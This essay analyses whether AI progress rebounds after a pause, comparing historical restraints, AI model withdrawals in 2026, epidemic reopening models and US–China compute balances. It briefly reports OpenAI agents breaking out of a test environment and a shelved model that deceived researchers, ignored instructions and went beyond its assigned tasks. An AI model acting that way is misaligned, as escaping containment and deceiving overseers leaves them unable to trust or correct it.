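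A halt to chip production would also slow the leading companies less at first than the table suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent. These developers could outbid other users for existing chips and keep expanding for some time. The delay after the halt depends on whether companies also stop building chip factories during it. If they stop, they couldn't quickly make up for the factories they hadn't started, but if they keep building, production could jump when the halt ends.

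Calero leaves limits on chip production out of his plan because he thinks the collateral damage would be "overwhelming". The limits would also restrict AI for medicine, science and ordinary business, most of which has little to do with the dangers he wants to slow. Chip limits leave the smallest overhang of the three restraints in the table, but they would probably harm the rest of the economy the most.

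## What happened when earlier restraints on technologies were lifted

Empirical evidence on the catch-up fraction has to come from other technologies that stopped and restarted, or from AI companies that withdrew or delayed models in 2026. To show how much lost progress returns after a pause, a case has to meet three conditions. First, something outside the technology must have caused the pause, because engineers stuck on a hard problem also speed up once they solve it. Second, the inputs, such as engines for cars or chips for AI, must have kept improving during the pause. Third, the restraint must have ended without new rules replacing it or a war changing how much people were willing to spend.

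### A search through several hundred graphs

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched for overhangs in other technologies, meaning a clear trend, then a flat stretch, then rapid growth back to the old trend. He went through several hundred graphs, mostly from a database of 135 technologies and from 21 case studies of technologies that might have advanced in sudden jumps. When a graph fit this pattern, he checked why growth had stopped and why it had resumed. He also considered bans that governments had later reversed.

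The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Apart from one new record in 1947, it barely changed until 1963. It then rose from 394 miles an hour to just over 600 in about two years, still slightly below the pre-war trend, and progress stopped again. The engine was the input that had improved. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, and a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963.

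The war explains why progress stopped in 1939 but not why it took until 1963 to resume. For much of that time jet engines existed, but the people who wanted to break records couldn't buy them, just as AI companies couldn't buy the newest chips if a government kept them for itself. The record-breakers also had little money. Heninger notes that if the technology had been more important, someone might have tried a jet engine sooner, and progress would have been smoother. AI companies have far more money, so they would probably be much quicker than the record-breakers to use improvements that had accumulated during a slowdown.

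Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, since their capacity stalled and then rose quickly back to its earlier trend. But it stalled because the next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once, where earlier generations had mostly needed one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, each time physicists found a new design. Neither case shows what happens when a government holds back a technology that engineers could have improved.

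Alcohol looked like a promising test case because the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. Heninger found no usable figures for the cost of making it before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest that the cost fell suddenly.

He concluded that overhangs are uncommon. He thinks progress after an AI pause would more likely resume at the same speed or slower, though he still considers a rebound plausible. This is partly because a ban drives away investors and skilled staff, which would make a rebound smaller. He also argues that governments rarely lift a ban completely. If he is right about that, few of his graphs could have shown a rebound, so the lack of rebounds in them is weak evidence about a pause that is fully lifted. One reader of the study raised a similar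 objection, finding the mechanism of an overhang convincing but thinking that history offered few examples because there had been few pauses.

Another reader pointed to AI itself, where researchers with new hardware have often beaten records quickly by trying algorithms that older machines could not run. This supports the idea that better chips allow sudden progress. But nobody had been restraining those researchers, so it doesn't show how much progress returns after a restraint is lifted.

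### Warships between the wars

Readers also suggested the naval treaties between the world wars. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their largest warships, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Aircraft improved greatly in those years, which made aircraft carriers much more useful. One reader counted seven large American carriers and one small one at the start of the Second World War. The reader estimated that the carrier fleet had grown more than eightfold by 1945, counting each small carrier as 0.3 of a large one.

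Heninger then looked at the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The US navy seemed to show an overhang, and perhaps the Italian navy did too, but the navies of the other great powers did not. A writer on naval history persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, because they mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten.

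Better figures would not settle the matter, because a navy's size depends mostly on how much its government wants to spend. American tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945, and the country was at war for most of that period. The naval writer argued that the United States would have built a great many ships in any war with Japan, and that without a war it would not have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945. If the treaty had left an overhang that countries could easily use, the other navies it had limited should also have grown unusually fast.

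The carriers do illustrate one danger of a long restraint. While the treaty limited the number of ships, aircraft changed which ships mattered most. An AI company could similarly spend a pause developing a new kind of model, then build that instead of a larger version of the old one. A forecast that extended the old trend would miss the most important change.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, without a treaty or inspections, while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, days after announcing that it would, and the United States followed two weeks later.

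| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |

(Britain carried out a few tests before and after the moratorium. France never joined it and tested its first bomb in 1960.)

In the sixteen months after the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958–61, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out 244 tests, about 15 a month, compared with 9 a month in 1958 and 4 a month in 1957. This looks like the rebound that critics of an AI pause expect.

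How much of the lost nuclear testing was made up after the moratorium depends on which earlier year is used as the baseline. At the 1957 rate, the United States and the Soviet Union would have carried out 192 tests from 1959 to 1962, and they had exceeded that total by the end of 1962. At the 1958 rate, they would have carried out 444, and they reached only 55 percent of that. Neither year is a good baseline, because testing was growing before 1958 and both governments hurried to finish tests that year before the moratorium began. Companies could similarly rush to complete their largest training runs before an AI pause with a known starting date.

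Preparation explains much of the Soviet surge. All 59 Soviet tests in 1961 took place in the last four months of the year, and nobody could have organised so many in the few days after the announcement. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later recalled that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the weapons scientists in July that tests would resume in the autumn. Some of the preparation may therefore have taken only a few months, but the scientists had been designing weapons throughout the moratorium and had plenty to test.

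American laboratories had also kept working on designs, but the United States was not ready to resume large tests. It carried out only ten tests in 1961, all underground, and did not begin a big atmospheric series until April 1962. President Kennedy ordered that series largely in response to the Soviet tests. Rivalry therefore contributed at least as much to the peak of 96 tests as the stock of untested designs did. In AI, too, the first company to resume large training runs could push the others to do more than they had planned.

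The number of tests is a poor measure of progress in weapons. The American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,200 in 1961, almost entirely without testing, because factories could keep producing designs that already worked. In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than three times as powerful as the largest American test, but it weighed about 27 tonnes and was too big to be a practical weapon. A better measure would be the explosive power of a warhead of a given weight, which yearly test counts don't measure.

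A nuclear test is more like a training run than a gain in capability. The moratorium on nuclear tests suggests that AI developers who keep designing models during a pause will carry out many large training runs soon after it ends. The moratorium doesn't show whether capability would return to its earlier path.

### AI models withdrawn or delayed in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government seemed to believe that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). Fable 5 came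 back worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 under a separate approval.

The order restricted who could use finished models but did not forbid training new ones. It may have slowed research slightly, because it also applied to foreigners on Anthropic's staff. Even so, Anthropic released another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 June, the day before Fable 5 returned. So a jump in capability after 1 July could not have been a rebound from a halt in training.

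OpenAI restricted training that summer, after its agents broke out of a test environment in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

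Astra was one of the models affected. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" abilities in cyberattacks and that it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

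OpenAI lifted its restrictions on each piece of work once that work met stricter security rules, and it moved safety research to the new systems first. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. If OpenAI made up for lost time afterwards, it did so under tighter rules, so the episode provides little evidence about pauses that end with a return to the old conditions.

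A few weeks later OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI could apply what it had learned from the shelved model to the next one, so the public missed a step in capability that the company had taken.

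### Capability scores before and after

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI tests into one score. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The last column of the table extends that trend past June 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Best released model | Score | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
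| 27 August | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 165.0 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 165.3 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 |

The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the score for Fable 5.2 comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November.

The best score barely moved over the summer, fell about two months behind the trend, and then rose steeply. That is the shape Heninger was looking for, but the rise looks steeper than it was, partly because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. Scores from different months therefore aren't strictly comparable. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has 164 points in Lee's comparison but 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6 Astra went from 166 to 169 by November.

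Comparing models within the same edition of the index avoids most of this problem. GPT-6 Astra was about 4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in Lee's comparison, and Fable 5.2 was 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in November. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the data behind the trend, so Fable 5.2 would score about 170 on that scale. That is about 2 points above the trend and well within Epoch AI's forecast range. By this estimate, progress from April to November was only slightly faster than the trend, although it was about twice as fast in the last two months.

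The best score has also stayed nearly flat and then jumped when no restraint was in place. GPT-5 reached 150.0 in August 2025, and the best score rose by only 0.3 points over the next three months before Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1. The 86 days between Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra weren't an unusually long wait for a new record, since the index had gone about 100 days without one at the end of 2024 and again in early 2025.

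Release dates can also make steady progress inside a company look like a sudden jump. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 1.2 points a month, about the speed of the trend, and the company delays all releases for three months. The public record stays flat and then rises by 3.6 points in a day. GPT-6 Astra existed by early August, so at least some of the jump on 3 September came from release timing.

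It is also unclear whether caution caused the lull. Writing during the lull, Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back. But he also listed less flattering explanations, including a wish to cut spending before going public and a shortage of computing power. The fast progress in the autumn could also reflect the recursive self-improvement that Amodei describes.

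On a second index, run by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra only equalled Fable 5.1 in September, but at about 40 percent of the cost per task. By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of Epoch AI's index, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. So shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not leave OpenAI behind for long.

### How close the cases come to a fair test

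| Case | Outside cause | Inputs kept improving | Clean lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | Yes at first (war), unclear after 1945 | Yes | Partly, as jet engines became available |
| Naval treaties | Yes | Yes | No, rearmament and war followed |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but amid a worsening rivalry |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Yes, but it did not stop training | Yes | Nearly, with Mythos 5 returning in stages |
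| OpenAI's training pause | No, its own models' behaviour | Yes | No, stricter rules replaced it |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No, the model's own faults | Yes | No, OpenAI released a different model |

The nuclear moratorium is the closest comparison, and the only one of the six cases in which the main competitors all stopped at the same time and could later resume at will. However, its yearly figures count tests, not the quality of weapons. The land speed record has a good measure of performance but involved only a few enthusiasts with small budgets. The two cases suggest, at most weakly, that activity surges after a restraint is lifted, while performance returns at most partway to its old trend.

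The AI cases of 2026 were also too short to show whether lost progress was regained. Scores on Epoch AI's index rise 14 points a year, so a complete two-week halt would set a company back about half a point, while the uncertainty in a single model's score is around 3 points in either direction. Nobody could tell from the scores whether the company later regained all of that half point or none. Even a three-month halt would set it back only 3.5 points, about as much as new models normally scatter around the trend. After a one-year halt, full catch-up and no catch-up would differ by 14 points, which would be easy to detect on the index.

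Researchers would also need to know how capable each model was when its training ended, because release dates may depend on safety tests, prices or a government order. Companies have those figures and could publish them later without releasing the models.

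## How a slowdown ends and who stays outside it

Few of the historical restraints ended with a simple return to the old conditions. How a restraint on AI ends matters because an overhang does little harm until someone uses it. Chips barred from frontier training can still run existing models for customers, and an algorithm that nobody may try at full scale doesn't improve the best model. The harm comes when a developer puts the accumulated improvements into a large training run. All developers can do this at once if a government suddenly lifts the restraint, and a single developer can do it early by evading the restraint.

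### Four endings

A slowdown can end on a fixed date, in steps as a ceiling rises, when developers meet a safety condition, or when the restraint collapses. The table compares these endings using the invented figures from the one-year pause. The catch-up fraction is 0.8, and catching up takes six months unless the table gives another time.

| Ending | Speed afterwards (powers of ten a year) | Time for half a power of ten |
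|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, after one year | 2.6 | 2.3 months |
| Fixed date, with companies ready to catch up in three months | 4.2 | 1.4 months |
| Ceiling that releases the lost progress over two years | 1.4 | 4.3 months |
| Safety condition that developers meet once, after two years | 4.2 | 1.4 months |
| Safety condition at every new level | 0.5 | 12 months |
| Collapse after three years | 5.8 | 1 month |

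(In the fifth row, protection grows by half a power of ten a year, and capability may rise only as fast as protection.)

A fixed end date lets companies prepare. They could have data, code and chips ready for the day the slowdown ends, much as Soviet scientists had weapon designs ready in 1961. The second row shows the effect if this preparation halves the time they need to catch up.

A rising ceiling prevents a jump only if it stays in place until the overhang is used up. If the ceiling rises at the normal speed of one power of ten a year after the one-year pause, the overhang of 0.8 powers of ten never shrinks, and removing the ceiling five years later would still release all of it. If the ceiling rises more slowly, the overhang grows. To use up the overhang within two years, the ceiling has to rise by 1.4 powers of ten a year, which is faster than normal progress. A government that thinks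 normal progress is too fast therefore has to keep enforcing its ceiling, or wait for the growth of chips and algorithms to slow.

The effect of a safety condition depends heavily on whether developers must meet it once or at every new level, as the earlier example of a halt that ended when the risk gap closed showed.

Collapse is the worst ending in the table because it can come after many years, when the overhang is largest. Nobody chooses the date, so safety teams can't prepare for it, and developers who have secretly prepared get a head start. The AI Futures Project considers this mainly a danger of international agreements. It thinks such agreements could last for years or even decades, while the United States could slow down alone for only about a year.

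### What epidemic studies found about reopening

Bärwolff (2021), in *Modeling of COVID-19 propagation with compartment models*, simulated a 30-day German lockdown that cut contacts to a fifth of normal. Starting it on 16 March 2020, the date of the real lockdown, delayed the peak but hardly lowered it. Starting it about two months later, on the day the number of infectious people was rising fastest, worked better, but a second wave still followed. Bärwolff concludes that a stepwise return to normal is the most efficient way to get past the peak.

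Under the SIR formula, reopening in two steps instead of one can greatly lower the peak of infections. In the earlier example with an R0 of 3, distancing ended with 99 percent of people still susceptible, and infections later peaked at 29.5 percent. If contacts first return to half their normal level and stay there until the wave ends, that wave peaks at 6 percent and leaves 42 percent of people susceptible. Fully reopening then causes a second peak of 1 percent. However, the intermediate step takes months, and more than half the population catches the disease during it.

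The second peak is so low because those infections left fewer people susceptible. A rising ceiling in AI uses up nothing comparable, but it limits how much of the overhang developers can use at once, which gives people time to build protection.

Mukhamadiarov, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Social distancing and epidemic resurgence in agent-based susceptible-infectious-recovered models*, found that waiting longer before reopening can also prevent a large rebound. They simulated 100,000 people under four patterns of contact and started distancing when 10 percent were infectious. Infections rebounded sharply if distancing ended too early. The rebound stayed manageable if distancing lasted at least three times as long as an unrestrained outbreak would have taken to peak, which they put at about two months for Covid-19.

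By then the disease had died out in most small groups and survived in only a few places, where health workers could find the remaining cases through testing and contact tracing. The total number of people ever infected fell to between a third and a quarter. The standard SIR equations can't produce this result, because in them infections never quite reach zero. The result depended on keeping long-distance contacts below 5 percent of all contacts, since travellers could otherwise carry the virus back to places free of it.

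A simulation of São Paulo shows what such a reintroduction can do. Cases fell after the city relaxed distancing in July 2020, even though surveys had found antibodies in at most 12 percent of residents. *Local protection bubbles* (Pinto, Magalhães and colleagues, 2023) suggests that immune people happened to surround many infectious people, which shielded others nearby. This protection was fragile because most of the city was still susceptible.

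Pinto and colleagues simulated people moving at random on a grid, with some staying put to represent distancing. When they lowered the distancing rate from 46 to 20 percent from 12 July, infections kept falling apart from a slight, temporary rise, and 12.7 percent of the population had caught the virus 100 days later. When they also added one infected person on the first day, a second wave rose higher than the first, and the total reached 19.7 percent. With the same new case but a distancing rate of 40 percent, the second wave was mostly lower than the first, and the total was 15.1 percent.

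The single new case overstates the danger from one traveller, because each simulated person stands for 33,604 residents. But the comparison between the two distancing rates is still useful, because the same imported case did much less harm when the city had relaxed distancing only slightly.

### Why a restraint on AI becomes harder to hold

In simulations by Mukhamadiarov and colleagues, long distancing leaves fewer outbreaks, and those are easier to control. As Calero argues, a long restraint on AI has the opposite effect, because the forbidden capability becomes cheaper and more developers can reach it.

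CNAS, an American think tank, projected in 2024 that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or tenfold every 20 months. Suppose that five organisations can afford a forbidden training run today, that each tenfold fall in cost multiplies their number by ten, and that each organisation has a 1 percent chance per year of evading the ban. The chance that at least one evades it within a year is then 5 percent today, 39 percent after 20 months and 99 percent after 40 months.

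Each potential violator also has more to gain the longer a restraint lasts. With a catch-up fraction of 0.8, a developer that broke the restraint after one year could train with about six times the effective compute of the best permitted model, and after three years with about 250 times. These figures assume that the developer has as many chips as a leading company and that the restraint does not limit research on algorithms. Limiting that research would also slow the fall in training costs, but inspectors would have to monitor many more people.

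Better enforcement could offset part of this growth. The AI Futures Project wants governments to act now to limit "dark compute", or unmonitored chips, because such chips would be a threat under any later agreement. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways to check compliance. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips is much easier to find than a small one, so inspectors would have the most trouble late in a long restraint, when a small data centre might be enough.

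### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, a participant in the 2023 debate, had the opposite worry. He saw a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. A government might pass an indefinite ban, or make its safety rules so strict that they amounted to one. It might also keep extending a pause meant to be short. Germany's nuclear moratorium of 2011, for example, was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete exit from nuclear power.

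Barnett thought an AI pause would be especially hard to end, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. The overhang also grows the longer the pause lasts, which gives the government more and more reason to extend it. He also expected that a pause of more than a few decades would require intrusive surveillance and probably a world government.

His historical examples don't all support him. He lists the 1958 nuclear test moratorium as a temporary ban that became permanent, because a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground. But the moratorium had already collapsed in 1961, and more than 200 tests followed before the treaty. The example supports the worry that a pause will end in a sudden rebound at least as well as it supports the worry that a pause will never end.

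An endless pause would not produce a jump. Its drawbacks would be the lost benefits of AI and the powers governments would need to enforce it. A fixed end date guards against an endless pause but makes a jump more likely, while an open-ended safety condition makes a jump less likely but an endless pause more likely. A ceiling that rises automatically unless officials decide otherwise reduces both dangers, though officials could still keep blocking the increases.

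### Developers outside the restraint

Developers in countries that don't take part resemble the imported case in São Paulo. They can continue after everyone else has stopped, and they may cause the danger the slowdown was meant to postpone. But a traveller's virus spreads as easily as anyone else's, whereas an outside developer may be months behind and short of chips. Unlike a virus, an outside developer can also push the others to abandon the slowdown.

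The debate is mostly about China. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because it would let China catch up quickly, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the warnings of American AI leaders "fearmongering".

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, argues that the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is in computing power. It leads China by only a few months in research but has about nine times as much AI compute. Other estimates are lower. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the ratio at about seven, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives shares of 77 and 12 percent, a ratio of about six.

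The argument applies to pacing in which companies limit research but keep selling AI services. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, if both have equally capable models, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. By the same reasoning, the American company could match its competitor's speed with a little under a third of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. It could instead use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company and still extend its lead.

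If the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research, while the United States has nine units and also uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run AI workers, 17 times China's 0.5. Parrack thinks this would allow several defending AI systems for every Chinese attacker.

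He adds that pacing may slow overall progress only a little, because accidents also cause delays. By the time he wrote, accidents had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving AI agents. It is unclear how much of that delay a slower pace would have avoided.

### Three objections to the compute argument

Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute while the United States can't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes a strong case for this objection, arguing that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans. It says China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* likewise says that China could catch up or take the lead by concentrating its compute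 better.

Pooling compute would reduce the room for pacing but not eliminate it. Suppose the largest American company has a fifth of American compute, or 1.8 units, and China gives its whole unit to one laboratory. The company's advantage falls from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold, so it needs 56 percent of its compute to match China's research speed, up from 29 percent. China would also have no compute left to serve customers.

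CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make it harder to pool enough chips. But an American cap on training runs would limit how many chips China needs to keep up. CNAS expected that countries without access to better chips would soon be unable to afford to keep pace with the frontier, but this too assumes that the frontier keeps advancing.

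The second objection is that controls on chip exports to China might fail. Anthropic describes one version of 2028 in which the United States has tightened the controls and kept its compute advantage, and another in which it has left loopholes open and Chinese companies have caught up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that the controls can preserve a lead in models, since the gap fell from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three while the controls were getting stricter. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on that lead. It matters less for Parrack's argument, which depends on how many chips each side has but still requires the controls to work.

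The third objection is that the United States might also lose its lead by accident. It could see how good China's released models were, but it might not know about stronger ones that Chinese companies had not released. Overestimating the lead would matter more the smaller the lead was when the slowdown began.

### Whether slowing the leader slows its rivals

An American slowdown might slow China as well. Chinese companies learn partly by distillation, training their models on the output of stronger ones. The AI Futures Project points out that a slowdown would leave them with weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely, because Chinese companies would progress more slowly without new American work to copy.

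*America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, extends this idea, suggesting that if Chinese progress mostly follows American progress, slowing American models alone might slow AI everywhere without a treaty. The essay presents this as speculation and notes that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques now central to American models. It also calls for measurements of how much each foreign model owes to American ones. Without them, the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need a year to catch up is only an educated guess. If the American lead is two to three months, as Asia Society reports, the same reasoning implies that China would catch up within three to nine months of a halt.

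Opponents of a slowdown argue that it uses up a lead the United States will need later, when AI is close to the most dangerous capabilities. A slowdown would also leave more companies level with each other, so any later agreement would need more participants.

The AI Futures Project accepts that a slowdown seems likely at first sight to shrink the American lead over China, but thinks it could do the opposite because security is poor. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If they improved their security during a slowdown, the United States could have a larger usable lead when it mattered most. This depends on security improving faster than the lead shrinks, and a company that slowed its research without protecting its models would lose ground and still be exposed to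 theft.

If China comes close to overtaking, the AI Futures Project would have the United States speed up again. Lifting every limit at once would release American companies' whole overhang in the middle of a race, and their large stock of chips would make the jump bigger. But if Parrack's figures are right, the companies could keep what remained of their lead just by matching China's research speed, which would take less than a third of their compute, or a little over half if China had pooled its compute.

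A staged ending could therefore avoid a jump even with a rival outside the restraint, as long as the leader has compute to spare and the ceiling stays in place until developers have used up the overhang. Safety conditions at every new level could also avoid a jump, if the leader still has time to meet them when a rival is close. If the restraint ended on a fixed date, after developers met a one-time condition, or because it collapsed, there would be a jump wherever it had left a large overhang.
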